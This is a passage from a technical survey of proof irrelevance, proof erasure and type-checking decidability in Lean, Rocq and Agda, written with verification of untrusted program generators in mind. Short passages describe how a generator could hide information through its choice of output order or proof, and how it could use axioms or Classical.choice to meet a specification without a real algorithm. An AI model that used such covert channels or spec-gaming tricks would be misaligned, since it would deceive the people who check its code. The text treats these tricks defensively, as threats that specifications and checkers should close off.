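Their definition of `≤` passes, but the one in Rocq's standard library does not. The library's definition has two constructors. The first proves `n ≤ n`, and the second turns a proof of `m ≤ n` into a proof of `m ≤ n + 1`. A proof of `3 ≤ 3` would normally use the first, but under a false assumption that `3 ≤ 2` it could also use the second. To determine which constructor a proof used, the checker would have to decide whether the assumptions are contradictory, and no algorithm can do that in general.

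Another of their examples is a program that takes a proof that one number divides another and returns the quotient. Given a proof that 3 divides 12, it returns 4. This is allowed, despite its resemblance to the forbidden `witness` function, because 3 and 12 leave only one possible quotient and the program recomputes it from those two numbers. By contrast, the proposition that 12 has a proper divisor has four possible witnesses: 2, 3, 4 and 6.

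### Rocq's ordinary Prop

Proof assistants differ in where they apply irrelevance and in which proofs they let programs inspect. Rocq's ordinary `Prop` restricts inspection, but two proofs of the same proposition are not definitionally equal. Gilbert and colleagues object that users accept this restriction and get "no payback".

They illustrate this with numbers that carry a proof of being at most `k`. Adding three such numbers as `(a + b) + c` or as `a + (b + c)` gives the same number, but with different proofs of the bound. To show that addition is associative, the user also has to prove that these two proofs are equal. For `≤` this takes a short induction. For an arbitrary proposition it may be impossible, so the user has to assume irrelevance as an axiom. Felicissimo and colleagues point out that an axiom has no computation rule, so a closed expression for a natural number may stop reducing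 before it reaches a numeral.

In return, Rocq's users can pattern-match on equality and accessibility proofs without the complications of definitional irrelevance. But to unfold a function defined by recursion on an accessibility proof, the checker has to evaluate that termination proof, which can take a very long time.

Felicissimo and colleagues measured how a termination proof affects checking time, using an evaluator for System F, a small typed language, whose termination proof is long and intricate. They tried to prove 2ⁿ⁺¹ = 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ by running the evaluator on numbers encoded in System F. With the termination proof in ordinary `Prop`, the case n = 2 took 38 seconds, and n = 3 had not finished after 30 minutes. In a modified version of Rocq that unfolds the evaluator without inspecting the termination proof, n = 3 took 0.005 seconds. For a greatest-common-divisor function with a short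 termination proof, the two methods took the same time. So in ordinary `Prop`, a generator's choice of termination proof can make later checks impractical, even though it doesn't affect the results.

### Irrelevant arguments

*Intensionality, Extensionality, and Proof Irrelevance in Modal Type Theory* (Pfenning, 2001) makes irrelevance depend on where a term occurs instead of on its type. In an irrelevant position, a term counts as equal to any other term of the same type, even if that type is `Nat`.

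Abel and Scherer (2012), in *On Irrelevance and Algorithmic Equality in Predicative Type Theory*, extended Pfenning's theory to universes and to types that programs compute by recursion. They write `(x ÷ U) → T` for the type of functions that take an irrelevant argument `x` of type `U`. The body of such a function may not return `x` or branch on it. It may only use `x` inside another irrelevant argument. In simplified form, the rule for comparing two calls is:

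> If f ≡ g : (x ÷ U) → T, and u and v both have type U, then f u ≡ g v.

The arguments `u` and `v` need not be related, because a function that can't use its argument is effectively constant.

With this design, programmers don't have to sort their types into propositions and data in advance. Abel and Scherer point out that under a fixed division, anyone who needs a structure both as a proof and as data has to define it twice. They proved that their theory is consistent and that its equality is decidable. Agda adopted irrelevant arguments.

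One drawback is that the result type `T` may not depend on `x`, except in irrelevant positions. For example, a function can't take a type `X` irrelevantly and return an element of `X`. Programmers also have to mark the irrelevant arguments of each function or constructor, because irrelevance is not a property of the proposition.

Agda later extended irrelevance to record fields and let programs read those fields in irrelevant positions. Gilbert and colleagues describe how this made version 2.5.3 inconsistent. A wrapper was supposed to make `true` and `false` indistinguishable, but a function could recover the original value in an irrelevant position, which let users derive a contradiction. Agda's developers fixed the problem with the researchers' help.

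### Strict propositions in Rocq and Agda

Gilbert and colleagues added a universe of strict propositions to Rocq, where it is called `SProp`, and to Agda. Any two proofs of a strict proposition are definitionally equal. They proved that the underlying theory is consistent and compatible with univalence, and that its type checking is decidable.

Univalence is an axiom from homotopy type theory under which every one-to-one correspondence between two types gives a proof that the types are equal. The type of Booleans corresponds to itself in two ways: the first leaves `true` and `false` alone, and the second swaps them. Converting `true` along the first equality proof gives `true`, and converting it along the second gives `false`. If the two proofs were equal, `true` would equal `false`.

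Strict propositions avoid this clash because, by default, programs may open only proofs of `False` to produce data, which is a severe limit. When Massot (2018), in *Proof irrelevance*, asked on the Lean community's chat server whether the work was relevant to Lean, Gabriel Ebner objected that "you can't even cast along equations". Later practice supports him. According to Felicissimo and colleagues, Rocq users still turn to ordinary `Prop` when they need equality or accessibility, and Agda users don't use strict propositions at all. Rocq has an option that allows conversion along strict equalities, but Broekhoff shows that with this option and one further axiom, a term can reduce to itself forever.

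A smaller drawback comes from how Rocq recognizes strict proofs. It marks each variable as relevant or irrelevant so that it can skip proofs without first working out their types. To keep these marks reliable, Rocq can't automatically treat a strict proposition as an ordinary type, as it does a proposition in `Prop`, so users sometimes have to wrap it explicitly. The Coq reference manual page *SProp (proof irrelevant propositions)* also notes that the elaborator does not always determine early enough that a type is a strict proposition.

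### Lean's built-in rule

Lean has definitional proof irrelevance and also lets programs pattern-match on proofs of any proposition that passes the subsingleton criterion. Elements of a subset type are automatically equal when their underlying values are, and users can still use equations to convert values between types and define functions by recursion on accessibility proofs. However, Lean is incompatible with univalence, and its treatment of accessibility makes type checking undecidable.

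The checker also misses some equalities that hold in the theory. Broekhoff gives an example with a function `f` that recurses on accessibility proofs. Let `a` be an unspecified proof that 1 is accessible. The checker can't unfold `f 1 a`, because `a` is a variable. But by proof irrelevance, `a` equals a proof `a'` built with the constructor, and `f 1 a'` unfolds to `f 0 b` for some proof `b`. The checker accepts `f 1 a ≡ f 1 a'` and `f 1 a' ≡ f 0 b`, but rejects `f 1 a ≡ f 0 b` when it compares the two directly. In rare cases, replacing one termination proof with another could therefore stop later code from type-checking. These missed equalities can make Lean reject valid code, but not accept false statements.

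Irrelevance alone does not cause these problems. *Reduction Free Normalization for a proof-irrelevant type of propositions* (Coquand, 2021) proves that definitional equality is decidable in a theory close to Lean's that has proof-irrelevant propositions but lacks inductive types such as accessibility. The method uses a single constant, `0`, that can stand for any proof.

Felicissimo and colleagues try to combine the advantages of these designs. They extend strict propositions with accessibility and with a form of equality that programs can use for conversion. By default, the equation that unfolds a recursive function is a theorem. The checker does not apply it automatically, so type checking stays decidable. The user can make the equation definitional for an individual proof, but the checker may then run forever. This option is convenient, and the researchers proved that it adds no new theorems.

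Some simple checks are very slow without the definitional equation. Rocq took 203 seconds to show that the greatest common divisor of 2⁹ and 2 is less than 5 when it applied the theorem step by step, and 0.002 seconds when it used the definitional equation.

### What irrelevance means for an untrusted generator

In Lean, a function's result can't depend on which proof it receives. Suppose a generator writes one function that produces a sorted list `ys` and another, `search`, that takes `ys` and a proof that it is sorted. The generator could try to send `search` a hidden message through its choice of proof. But if `p` and `q` both prove `Sorted ys`, then `search ys p` and `search ys q` are definitionally equal, so the choice can't change what `search` returns. A huge or deliberately obscure proof can't change the output either, though it can take the receiver a lot of time and memory to check.

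Proof irrelevance does not restrict which data the generator chooses when a specification allows several results. A function with the result type `{ d : Nat // 1 < d ∧ d < 12 ∧ 12 % d = 0 }` may return 2, 3, 4 or 6, and the generator decides which. Similarly, suppose the task is to sort personnel records by age, and the specification requires only a permutation in which ages never decrease. If five people are 40 years old, their records can appear in 120 different orders, all of which meet the specification. The generator could choose the order to favour certain people, or to encode almost seven bits of information from elsewhere in the records. To rule this out, the specification must fix the order of people of the same age, for example by requiring that they stay in their original order.

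## Removing the proofs before the program runs

A function's result can't depend on which proof it receives, so Lean's compiler leaves proofs out of the code it produces. This step is called erasure. Rocq also drops proofs when it translates a program into another programming language, such as OCaml or Haskell. This translation is called extraction.

Erasing proofs makes the program faster as well as tidier. If the compiler kept `sort_sorted`, every call to `sortWithProof` would sort the list and then go through it again to build a proof that no caller uses.

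### Erasing the sorting function

Here is `sortWithProof` from the insertion sort submission, with the arguments that the elaborator fills in written out:

```lean
def sortWithProof (xs : List Nat) :
    { ys : List Nat // Sorted ys ∧ Perm ys xs } :=
  @Subtype.mk (List Nat)
    (fun ys => Sorted ys ∧ Perm ys xs)
    (sort xs)
    (And.intro (sort_sorted xs) (sort_perm xs))
```

`Subtype.mk` is the constructor that the angle brackets stood for. It takes a type, a property, a value and a proof that the value has the property. Erasure then works like this:

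1. The compiler looks at the type of each argument. `List Nat` is itself a type, the `fun` expression returns propositions, and the last argument is a proof. Only `sort xs` is data.
2. It replaces the other three arguments with a placeholder, which gives `Subtype.mk □ □ (sort xs) □`.
3. The pair now holds only one piece of data, so the compiler drops the pair and keeps the data.

What remains is `sort xs`. The theorems `sort_sorted` and `sort_perm` and the lemmas behind them produce no code at all.

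In `insertNat`, the condition of the test `if n ≤ x` is a proposition. A program can't test whether a proposition has a proof, so the elaborator inserts a function that decides whether `n ≤ x` holds. This function returns either `isTrue` with a proof of `n ≤ x` or `isFalse` with a proof of its negation, and the program branches on the constructor. Erasure removes the proof and leaves an ordinary Boolean. The final program compares numbers and rearranges lists as it would without the proofs.

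### Erased but not ignored

Erasure removes a term before the program runs. It is easy to confuse with irrelevance, which lets the type checker treat two terms as equal without comparing them.

A program can run without storing a vector's length, but the type checker needs it. In a common definition, the constructor `cons` takes a number `n`, an element and a vector of length `n`, and builds a vector of length `n + 1`. Theocharis and Brady (2026) mark `n` as erased, so a running program stores only the elements. If the type checker also ignored lengths, `Vector Nat 0` and `Vector Nat 1` would be the same type, and a function that returns the first element of a nonempty vector would accept an empty one.

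Rocq's extraction also removes proofs in ordinary `Prop`, although the type checker does not treat two proofs of the same proposition as equal.

Erasure and irrelevance also differ for functions. Suppose `f` takes an erased number and returns a number. Theocharis and Brady prove that if `f` is closed, meaning it has no free variables, it returns the same number for every argument and compiles to that number. But if `f` is an unknown function, the checker does not accept `f 3` and `f 4` as definitionally equal. It would under Abel and Scherer's rule for irrelevant arguments.

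### Sorting by universe

Rocq and Lean use universes to determine what to remove. They remove types and proofs of propositions, and keep data. The only annotation programmers have to make is the choice between `Prop` and `Type`.

Erasure by universe sometimes keeps data that the program doesn't need. The number `n` in `cons` is data, so every cell of a vector would carry it even if the program never used it. Ghalayini and Krishnaswami (2023) mention a worse case in *Explicit Refinement Types*. The correctness proof of a sorting function might use a data type of permutations, whose elements could be much larger than the list. Erasure by universe would keep such a permutation if the function stored it in its result.

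An easy way to avoid this for vectors is to use the type `{ xs : List Nat // xs.length = n }`. It mentions `n` only in a proposition, so its elements are plain lists at run time. In *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq*, Annenkov, Milo and colleagues (2021) instead added a step after erasure that deletes arguments that functions and constructors never use, and proved that it preserves the program's results.

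### Arguments that leave no trace

Alexandre Miquel's implicit calculus of constructions, from 2001, has a second kind of function type for arguments that never appear in the program. For instance, a term of type `∀ n, Vector Nat n → Nat` is a single function that works on vectors of every length and doesn't take `n` as an argument. Programs in this calculus are in effect written in already erased form. However, type checking is undecidable, since the checker would have to reconstruct everything the programmer left out.

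In 2008, Bruno Barras and Bruno Bernardo designed a version with decidable type checking. Programmers write out the hidden arguments and mark them as implicit. The checker accepts a function with an implicit argument only if that argument no longer appears in the function's body after erasure. It erases terms before comparing them, so everything erased is also irrelevant. Vectors of different lengths still have different types, because the length is an ordinary argument of `Vector` and implicit only in `cons`.

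### Counting uses

Quantitative type theory, which Conor McBride proposed in 2016 and Robert Atkey revised in 2018, attaches a usage to each variable. A variable with usage 0 is unavailable at run time, one with usage 1 must be used exactly once, and one with usage ω can be used freely. Idris 2 is based on this theory, and Agda has a similar annotation, `@0`.

Abel, Danielsson and Eriksson (2026), in *A graded modal dependent type theory with erasure, formalized*, show how a checker can calculate usages from a term. If `f` takes an argument with usage `p`, then

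> uses in `f a` = uses in `f` + p × uses in `a`.

When `p` is 0, nothing in `a` counts as a use. For example, the identity function for all types takes a type `A` with usage 0 and a value `x` with usage ω, and returns `x`. If a program applies it to a type `B` and a value `b`, it mentions `B` but uses it zero times, so `B` can be erased, leaving `(λx. x) b` to run.

As with Abel and Scherer's irrelevant arguments, a function may not return an erased variable or branch on it, but the function's result type may depend on the variable. A programmer can therefore mark a vector's length as erased without turning it into a proposition, and the sorting function can return a list together with a proof that has usage 0.

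However, the checker has to get the usages right. According to Theocharis and Brady, when Idris 2 fills in an omitted argument, it sometimes picks a lower usage than the program needs, which can cause undefined behaviour at run time. A program with a valid proof could then misbehave because the compiler removed something the program needed, so the usage checker is part of the trusted base.

### Ghost variables

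Many verification tools let programmers declare ghost variables, which exist only for stating and proving properties. Ghalayini and Krishnaswami built a small language around them. In one of their examples, a function takes a ghost number `n` and a vector `v` of length `n`, and returns a number with a proof that it equals `n`. Erasure turns its type from the first line into the second:

> ∀ n : ℕ, (v : Vec A n) → { x : ℕ | x = n }
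>
> 1 → List A → ℕ

Here `1` is a type with a single element, which carries no information and stands in for the ghost number. The function splits `v` into a list and a proof about the list's length, calculates the length, and returns it with the proof. After erasure, it takes a dummy value and a list, and returns the list's length. Returning `n` directly would be faster and give the right answer, but the checker rejects it because `n` won't exist when the program runs.

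Languages with such types usually rely on an automated solver for the proofs. Ghalayini and Krishnaswami require explicit proofs instead, partly because solvers are large programs likely to contain soundness bugs. Types in their language never compute, so even a simple calculation step needs a proof, though shorthand notation hides much of the work. They proved in Lean that every program in the language erases to a program with ordinary types, and that the erased program has the properties its original type specified.

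### What it means for erasure to be correct

The kernel checks the full term, but the computer runs the erased one. To connect them, erasure needs a theorem like this:

> If t is a program of type Nat, then t computes to some number n under the rules of the type theory, and the erased version of t computes to the same n when it runs.

The theorem is stated only for programs that return numbers, but it also limits how erasure can affect functions that return other data. If erasure damaged a function that sorts lists of numbers, one could write a program that calls it on some list and returns the element that came out wrong, which the theorem rules out.

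Annenkov and colleagues point out that Rocq's standard extraction is an unverified OCaml program, so it could break guarantees that users have proved. The MetaCoq project, which formalizes Rocq's theory in Rocq itself, wrote a separate erasure procedure and proved it correct. The theorem covers closed, well-typed terms that don't rely on axioms. If such a term evaluates to a value, its erased version evaluates to the erased form of that value. The proof assumes that every computation in Rocq's type theory ends.

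Annenkov and colleagues built a complete translator around this procedure. They used it to produce smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money, and a web application in the language Elm. Some steps before erasure have no general correctness proof. For these steps, as in proof-carrying code, the translator on each run generates a proof that the new program equals the old one, and Rocq checks the proof.

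Users still have to trust Rocq, the code that reads a program into MetaCoq's format, and the code that prints the result in the target language. When the translator appeared, one of the conversions between MetaCoq's internal formats still lacked a proof that it preserves what a program computes. The translator could also be slow on large programs. Users can speed it up by extracting it to OCaml, but they then have to trust the unverified standard extraction again.

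### Proofs for languages with usage annotations

Theocharis and Brady proved in Agda that extraction is correct for closed programs in a type theory with erased and run-time terms. A closed program of type `Nat` becomes the number it stands for, and a closed function from numbers to numbers still gives the right result for every input. The theorem is about equality under the equations of the lambda calculus, a minimal language of functions, and not about a particular way of running the extracted term.

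Abel and colleagues prove correctness both for evaluators that compute arguments before a call and for those that wait until an argument is needed. Extraction can remove an erased argument completely if the evaluator waits, but if the evaluator computes arguments first, extraction has to keep the function's parameter and pass a dummy value. Otherwise, a function that takes a proof of `False` and would crash if called could crash immediately, because its body would no longer wait for an argument.

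When the target language evaluates arguments only as they are needed, the translation replaces most of the removed code with a term that loops forever. Evaluating such a term would make the program hang, so the correctness theorem also shows that evaluation never needs the removed code.

The proof defines what it means for an original term and an extracted term to behave alike, one type at a time:

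- Two terms of type `Nat` behave alike if both compute to the same number.
- Two functions behave alike if they give matching results for matching arguments. If the argument is erased, the results must match whatever the original argument was.
- No terms are related at the empty type, which has no elements.

Abel and colleagues then show, by induction on how a term is built, that every term behaves like its extraction. They checked all of this in Agda, and the formalization, including later extensions, is about 170,000 lines long. Their theory has functions, pairs, numbers and a universe, but not the general inductive types that Lean and Rocq programs routinely use.

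### Programs that rest on assumptions

A program's proofs often use axioms. A type checker treats an axiom like a free variable, which has a type but no definition. A term that depends on an axiom is called open, and it can get stuck, meaning that its computation stops because it needs the missing definition.

Abel and colleagues prove that erasure is still correct for an open program if three conditions hold:

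- The assumptions appear only in erased positions.
- They don't contradict each other.
- The program doesn't take apart an erased pair while computing a result, even if it uses the components only in erased positions.

The last condition is necessary because the pair might come from an assumption. The original program would then get stuck, because the assumption would never evaluate to a pair with two components.

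*Erased Postulates, Identity Types and Quotients* (Danielsson, 2026) extends the theorem to theories with equality proofs. A program can then assume function extensionality, the principle that two functions are equal if they always give equal results. It can also assume excluded middle and choice, if the assumptions are consistent together and the program uses them only in erased positions. As a practical test, Danielsson implemented finite sets as balanced search trees whose ordering proofs are erased.

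Conversions between types cause more trouble. Suppose a program has a value of type `P a`, needs one of type `P b`, and converts it with an erased proof that `a = b`. Under the rules of the type theory, the conversion takes effect only once the proof reduces to reflexivity. If the proof is an axiom, this never happens, and the original program is stuck. The compiled program doesn't contain the conversion, so it returns the value. The two programs therefore don't compute the same thing, and the theorem as stated above is false.

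Danielsson deals with this in two theorems. The first applies to programs with assumptions only if they contain no such conversions. The second allows the conversions, but only if every assumption can be proved in a stronger theory, where any two provably equal terms are definitionally equal. It guarantees that the compiled program reaches a number, and that the original program equals this number in the stronger theory once the proofs replace the assumptions. Function extensionality can be proved in the stronger theory, so programs may assume it.

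Propositional extensionality, the principle that logically equivalent propositions are equal, does not pass it. Lean has this principle as an axiom and also lets programs convert values along erased equality proofs, so neither theorem covers the combination. Lean's erasure may still be correct, but none of these results is a proof about Lean's own type theory or compiler, so anyone who relies on a compiled Lean program is trusting the compiler on this point.

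### How axioms affect running code

A contradictory axiom can do more than make a false theorem provable. Lean's function `List.head` returns the first element of a list, and requires a proof that the list is not empty. Suppose a generator submits this:

```lean
axiom bad : (xs : List Nat) → xs ≠ []

def first (xs : List Nat) : Nat := xs.head (bad xs)
```

Erasure removes `bad xs`, and the compiler doesn't have to produce sensible code for the empty list, because the proof rules that case out. Calling `first []` may crash the program or read memory that doesn't hold a list element. In the translation that Abel and colleagues use, an impossible branch becomes an infinite loop. They quote a similar warning in the Rocq manual that contradictory axioms "may lead to incorrect or non-terminating extracted terms".

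Even a consistent axiom can also cause wrong results. Univalence, for example, gives two different proofs that the type of Booleans equals itself. Danielsson considers two programs that each convert `true` along a different one of these proofs. One result is provably `true` and the other provably `false`. If the proofs are erased, Agda compiles both programs to essentially the same code, so at least one of them returns a value that contradicts a theorem about it. A language with erased univalence therefore has to restrict conversions along erased proofs. Lean avoids this particular problem because it is incompatible with univalence.

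Lean can't compute a value that comes from the axiom of choice, such as the unspecified divisor of 12. A generator could still use the axiom to avoid writing a sorting algorithm:

```lean
noncomputable def sortWithProof (xs : List Nat) :
    { ys : List Nat // Sorted ys ∧ Perm ys xs } :=
  Classical.choice (sorted_exists xs)
```

Here `sorted_exists xs` is a proof that the subset type has at least one element, and `Classical.choice` turns that proof into an element. The kernel accepts the definition, its type is exactly the specification, and choice is one of the three standard axioms that SafeVerify allows. But erasure removes the proof and leaves nothing that could produce a list, so Lean requires the definition to be marked `noncomputable`.

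If a generator uses choice only inside proofs, erasure removes it and the program runs normally. The receiver therefore can't tell from a submission's axioms whether it is a real sorting function whose proof uses choice or a definition that uses choice instead of sorting. The receiver also has to check that Lean can compile the function.

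## What undecidability prevents, and what it does not

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer for every input. The best-known example is the halting problem. In the 1930s, Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. This result does not rule out reliably verifying AI-written programs, even though correctness is a harder question than stopping.

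Verifying a program can involve three tasks: deciding whether it meets its specification, finding a proof that it does, and checking a proof that someone has supplied. The first two are undecidable in general, but the receiver of a program only has to check the proof. Proof checking is decidable in some type theories, but not in Lean's.

### Deciding whether a program is correct

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result to nearly every question about what programs do. If a question concerns a program's behaviour rather than its text, and the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, then no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program.

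Lean requires functions to terminate if people want to prove things about them, but this does not make correctness decidable. Suppose `haltsWithin M k` runs a Turing machine `M` for `k` steps and returns `true` if it has stopped by then. The following function always terminates:

```lean
def sortUnless (M : Machine) (xs : List Nat) : List Nat :=
  if haltsWithin M xs.length then [] else sort xs
```

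If `M` never halts, `sortUnless M` sorts every list correctly. If `M` halts after a million steps, the function sorts shorter lists correctly but returns the empty list for any list of a million or more numbers. An algorithm that could decide whether such functions sort correctly would also solve the halting problem.

A receiver who demands a proof avoids this problem, because the checker only has to check whether the submitted term proves the specification. If nobody can tell whether `M` halts, the generator can't prove `sortUnless M` correct, and the checker will reject it. The user loses nothing, because the generator can submit plain `sort` instead. Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, but a generator can choose a program it can prove correct.

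Lean treats termination in the same way. Vergo (2025) suggested in *Can we prove the Lean type checker is undecidable in lean?* that type checking might be undecidable because Lean has to check that recursive functions terminate. Mario Carneiro replied that Lean's termination checker doesn't try to solve the halting problem. If it can't establish that a function terminates, it rejects the function until the user supplies a proof, and no search is necessary after that.

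Carneiro added that every decidable type system rejects some programs that would work. The expression `if true then "hi" else 1` always returns text, but a checker for ordinary types rejects it as a `String` because one branch is a number. Lean can accept it because the type `if true then String else Nat` computes to `String`. If the condition were the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, Lean would reject the expression without trying to prove the hypothesis.

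### Finding a proof

In principle, a simple program can find any proof that exists. It lists all possible derivations, which are complete records of the typing rules used to reach a judgement, and stops when one ends in the required judgement. This is far too slow to be practical, and if no proof exists, the search never ends.

No algorithm can decide in every case whether the generator should give up looking for a proof. Suppose the statement to prove is that a machine `M` halts. If `M` halts, Lean can prove it by running `M` for enough steps. If `M` doesn't halt, the statement has no proof in Lean, assuming Lean's theory is sound. So an algorithm that could decide which statements have proofs would solve the halting problem.

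Some correct programs have no proof of correctness in Lean. Let `M` be a machine that searches through all Lean derivations for a proof of `False`. If Lean's theory is consistent, `M` never halts, so `sortUnless M` is a correct sorting function. But a Lean proof that `sortUnless M` is correct would give a Lean proof that Lean's theory is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

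The generator does all this work. It can search by any method, for any length of time, and the receiver sees only the result.

### Checking a finished term

Most typing rules follow the shape of the term. To check `f a`, for instance, the checker looks at `f` and then at `a`. One rule is different:

> If Γ ⊢ a : A and Γ ⊢ A ≡ B, then Γ ⊢ a : B.

The conversion rule lets a term with one type count as having any definitionally equal type. The term doesn't record where a derivation uses the rule or why the two types are equal, so the checker has to work out both. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) points out that this rule makes type checking undecidable in Dedukti, a proof checker whose users can add their own computation rules.

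With suitable computation rules, the problem becomes decidable. *Formal Verification of Proofs from Automated Theorem Provers for Higher-Order Logic* (2026) lists three conditions for Dedukti, besides a restriction on the form of the rules:

- Every computation ends.
- The order of the steps doesn't affect the final result.
- No step changes a term's type.

The checker can then reduce both types until no rule applies and compare the results. In *Decidability of Conversion for Type Theory in Type Theory*, Abel, Öhman and Vezzosi used Agda to prove an equality-checking algorithm correct for a small theory with functions, natural numbers and one universe.

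### Equality reflection

Extensional type theory, which Per Martin-Löf described in the 1980s, has a more generous definitional equality. Its equality reflection rule turns every provable equality into a definitional one:

> If Γ ⊢ p : a = b, then Γ ⊢ a ≡ b.

This is convenient for programmers. The function that joins two lists would no longer have to rewrite its type from length `0 + k` to length `k`, because the two lengths are provably equal. Van den Berg and den Besten (2021) quote a researcher who was upset when the field abandoned this approach, so that `0 + n = n` and `n + 0 = n` became "fundamentally different assertions".

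However, the proof `p` appears in the rule's premise but not in the resulting term. Suppose a generator submits this:

```lean
example (n : Nat) : haltsWithin M n = false := rfl
```

With equality reflection, `rfl` would be correct whenever any proof of the equality exists. The checker would have to find that proof itself or show that none exists, and no algorithm can always do this.

This problem does not arise if the generator submits the whole derivation, including `p`, because a program can then check each step. *Encoding of Predicate Subtyping with Proof Irrelevance in the λΠ-Calculus Modulo Theory* (2021) names NuPRL as an implementation of extensional type theory.

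F* also lets programmers leave out proofs. It turns the missing steps into logical formulas and sends them to Z3, an automatic solver. Z3 works within a resource limit and sometimes fails to prove a true formula. F* then rejects the program, and the programmer or generator can add intermediate steps and try again. If a bug made Z3 report a false formula as proved, F* would accept an incorrect program, so Z3 is part of F*'s trusted base.

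### How a Lean equality can encode a Turing machine

Lean does not have equality reflection, but checking Lean terms is still undecidable. Carneiro's argument for this combines proof irrelevance with recursion on accessibility proofs. He gave it in his 2019 thesis, and *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents it again.

Programmers normally use accessibility to show that a function calls itself on smaller and smaller numbers. Carneiro reverses the order and assumes a proof `h` that 0 is accessible under "greater than". This assumption is false, because it implies that counting up from 0 must eventually stop, but a type checker has to work with whatever assumptions the context contains, even contradictory ones.

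For a Turing machine `M`, he then defines a function by recursion on such proofs. In outline, it looks like this:

> f n h = if haltsWithin M n then 0 else f (n + 1) h′

Here `h′` is a proof that `n + 1` is accessible, which the function gets by unpacking `h`. Now consider whether `f 0 h` is definitionally equal to `0`:

1. Since `h` is a variable, it contains nothing to unpack. But by proof irrelevance, it equals a proof that does use the accessibility constructor, so the equation for `f` applies.
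2. The equation turns `f 0 h` into `if haltsWithin M 0 then 0 else f 1 h₁`, where `h₁` is a proof that 1 is accessible.
3. If `M` has not halted yet, this computes to `f 1 h₁`, and the same reasoning applies again.
4. If `M` halts after `k` steps, the condition becomes true at `f k hₖ`, and the result is `0`. If `M` never halts, the unfolding goes on forever.

`rfl` is a valid proof of `f 0 h = 0` exactly when `M` halts, so an algorithm that always decided whether the proof is valid would solve the halting problem.

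The argument doesn't work for Rocq's ordinary `Prop`, where computation stops at the variable `h` because the equation for `f` applies only when the proof is an explicit application of the constructor. In his reply to Vergo, Carneiro says that Rocq's type checking is decidable and that Lean's is undecidable "for the 'wrong' reasons".

Carneiro also says there that his thesis passes quickly over two steps. A full proof must show in detail that definitional equality can simulate a Turing machine. It must also show that `f 0 h` and `0` are *not* definitionally equal when `M` runs forever. The second step requires proving that definitional equality doesn't make everything equal under contradictory assumptions, which he describes as very hard.

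The false assumption also limits the effect of undecidability. Because `h` is contradictory, it implies any statement, so a generator can prove `f 0 h = 0` for every machine by deriving a contradiction from `h`. Only the validity of the short proof `rfl` depends on whether `M` halts. When Carneiro posted an earlier version of the argument on the Lean community's chat server in 2018, he noted that the other known examples of undecidable definitional equality also used contradictory assumptions.

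### A computation that never ends

Some Lean terms compute forever without any false assumption. Abel and Coquand (2020), in *Failure of Normalization in Impredicative Type Theory with Proof-Irrelevant Propositional Equality*, found one that uses only propositional extensionality, which is among Lean's standard axioms. Here is a version of it in Lean 4:

```lean
def True' : Prop := ∀ p : Prop, p → p

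def selfApply : True' → True' :=
  fun z => z (True' → True') id z

def om : True' := fun A a =>
  cast (propext ⟨fun _ => a, fun _ => id⟩) selfApply

def Om : True' := selfApply om
```

`True'` is the proposition that every proposition implies itself. It is impredicative, meaning it quantifies over all propositions, including ones that mention `True'`. This lets `selfApply` in effect apply a proof `z` of `True'` to itself.

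The proof `om` takes a proposition `A` and a proof `a` of it. Both `A` and `True' → True'` are true, so they are equal by propositional extensionality. The function `cast` uses this equality to convert `selfApply` into a proof of `A`.

`Om` then computes as follows:

1. `Om` unfolds to `selfApply om`.
2. This applies `om` to the proposition `True' → True'`, its proof `id`, and finally `om` again.
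3. `om` now converts `selfApply` from `True' → True'` to `True' → True'`. Since the two types are identical, the conversion has no effect, and Lean removes it without inspecting the equality proof.
4. What remains is `selfApply om`, the term from the first step.

This refuted Benjamin Werner's 2008 conjecture that computations in a theory of this kind always end. But `Om` is only a needlessly complicated proof of a true statement, and Abel and Coquand point out that it does not make the theory inconsistent.

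Because of proof irrelevance, Lean usually does not need to evaluate `Om`, but Carneiro gives a case where it does. He defines a proposition `Foo` whose only constructor takes a proof of `True'`. Since `Foo` passes the subsingleton criterion, a program may pattern-match on a proof of `Foo` and return the number 1. He then uses `Om` to build the proof of `Foo`, and uses `rfl` to check that the result is 1. Lean tries to evaluate the proof until the constructor appears, which never happens.

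Abel and Coquand left three questions open, and researchers have since made progress on them:

- Is type checking decidable with strict propositions that are impredicative? The 2021 decidability proof by Coquand covers impredicative propositions and also shows that every term has a normal form, but his theory has no operation like `cast`.
- Could type checking be decidable with Werner's rule, which removes a conversion between identical types without inspecting the proof? It might be, since the checker need not evaluate proofs in order to compare them. *AdapTT* (2025) reports a positive result by Pujet and colleagues for observational type theory, a different system in which conversions follow the structure of the types. It also warns that a rule for merging two successive conversions into one would let users encode the untyped lambda calculus, whose programs can run forever.
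- Do all computations end under Werner's rule if propositions are not impredicative? The two counterexamples in the paper don't settle this, because both use impredicativity.

For Lean itself, Carneiro's argument already rules out decidable type checking, whatever the answers to these questions.

### What checkers do instead

Lean's kernel recognizes many definitional equalities but not all. In Carneiro's example, it can't unfold `f 0 h`, because `h` is a variable, so it rejects `rfl` even if `M` halts after one step. *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (2026) notes that any checker for Lean that always terminates must miss some valid terms. It also mentions that, because of the kernel's gaps, a term can pass the check and then fail it after one step of computation.

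These gaps rarely matter in practice. In 2019 Floris van Doorn wrote on the Lean community's chat server that he had never encountered a valid proof that the kernel rejected for this reason, and that users can always add detail to help the checker. In Broekhoff's example, where Lean rejects `f 1 a ≡ f 0 b`, a generator can succeed by naming the middle term `f 1 a'`:

```lean
example : f 1 a = f 0 b :=
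  (rfl : f 1 a = f 1 a').trans (rfl : f 1 a' = f 0 b)
```

Checkers have limits for computations that take too long or never end. According to Carneiro, many, but not all, parts of Lean's kernel have a timeout or a depth limit. His checker, Lean4Lean, stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls to its main functions. That limit is high enough to check all of Mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics. Proofs that run a long calculation inside the checker are the most likely to exceed it.

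If a checker limits the number of nested calls rather than the running time, the same term gets the same answer on a fast computer and a slow one, so a generator can test its proof before submitting it.

Missed equalities and time limits make a checker incomplete (it rejects some valid terms) but not unsound. The checker accepts a term only after finding a complete chain of rule applications that gives the term its type. If a missed equality or a time limit keeps it from finding one, it doesn't accept the term. Carneiro describes the relation that Lean computes as an "underapproximation" of the true one, meaning that everything Lean accepts is valid in the theory.

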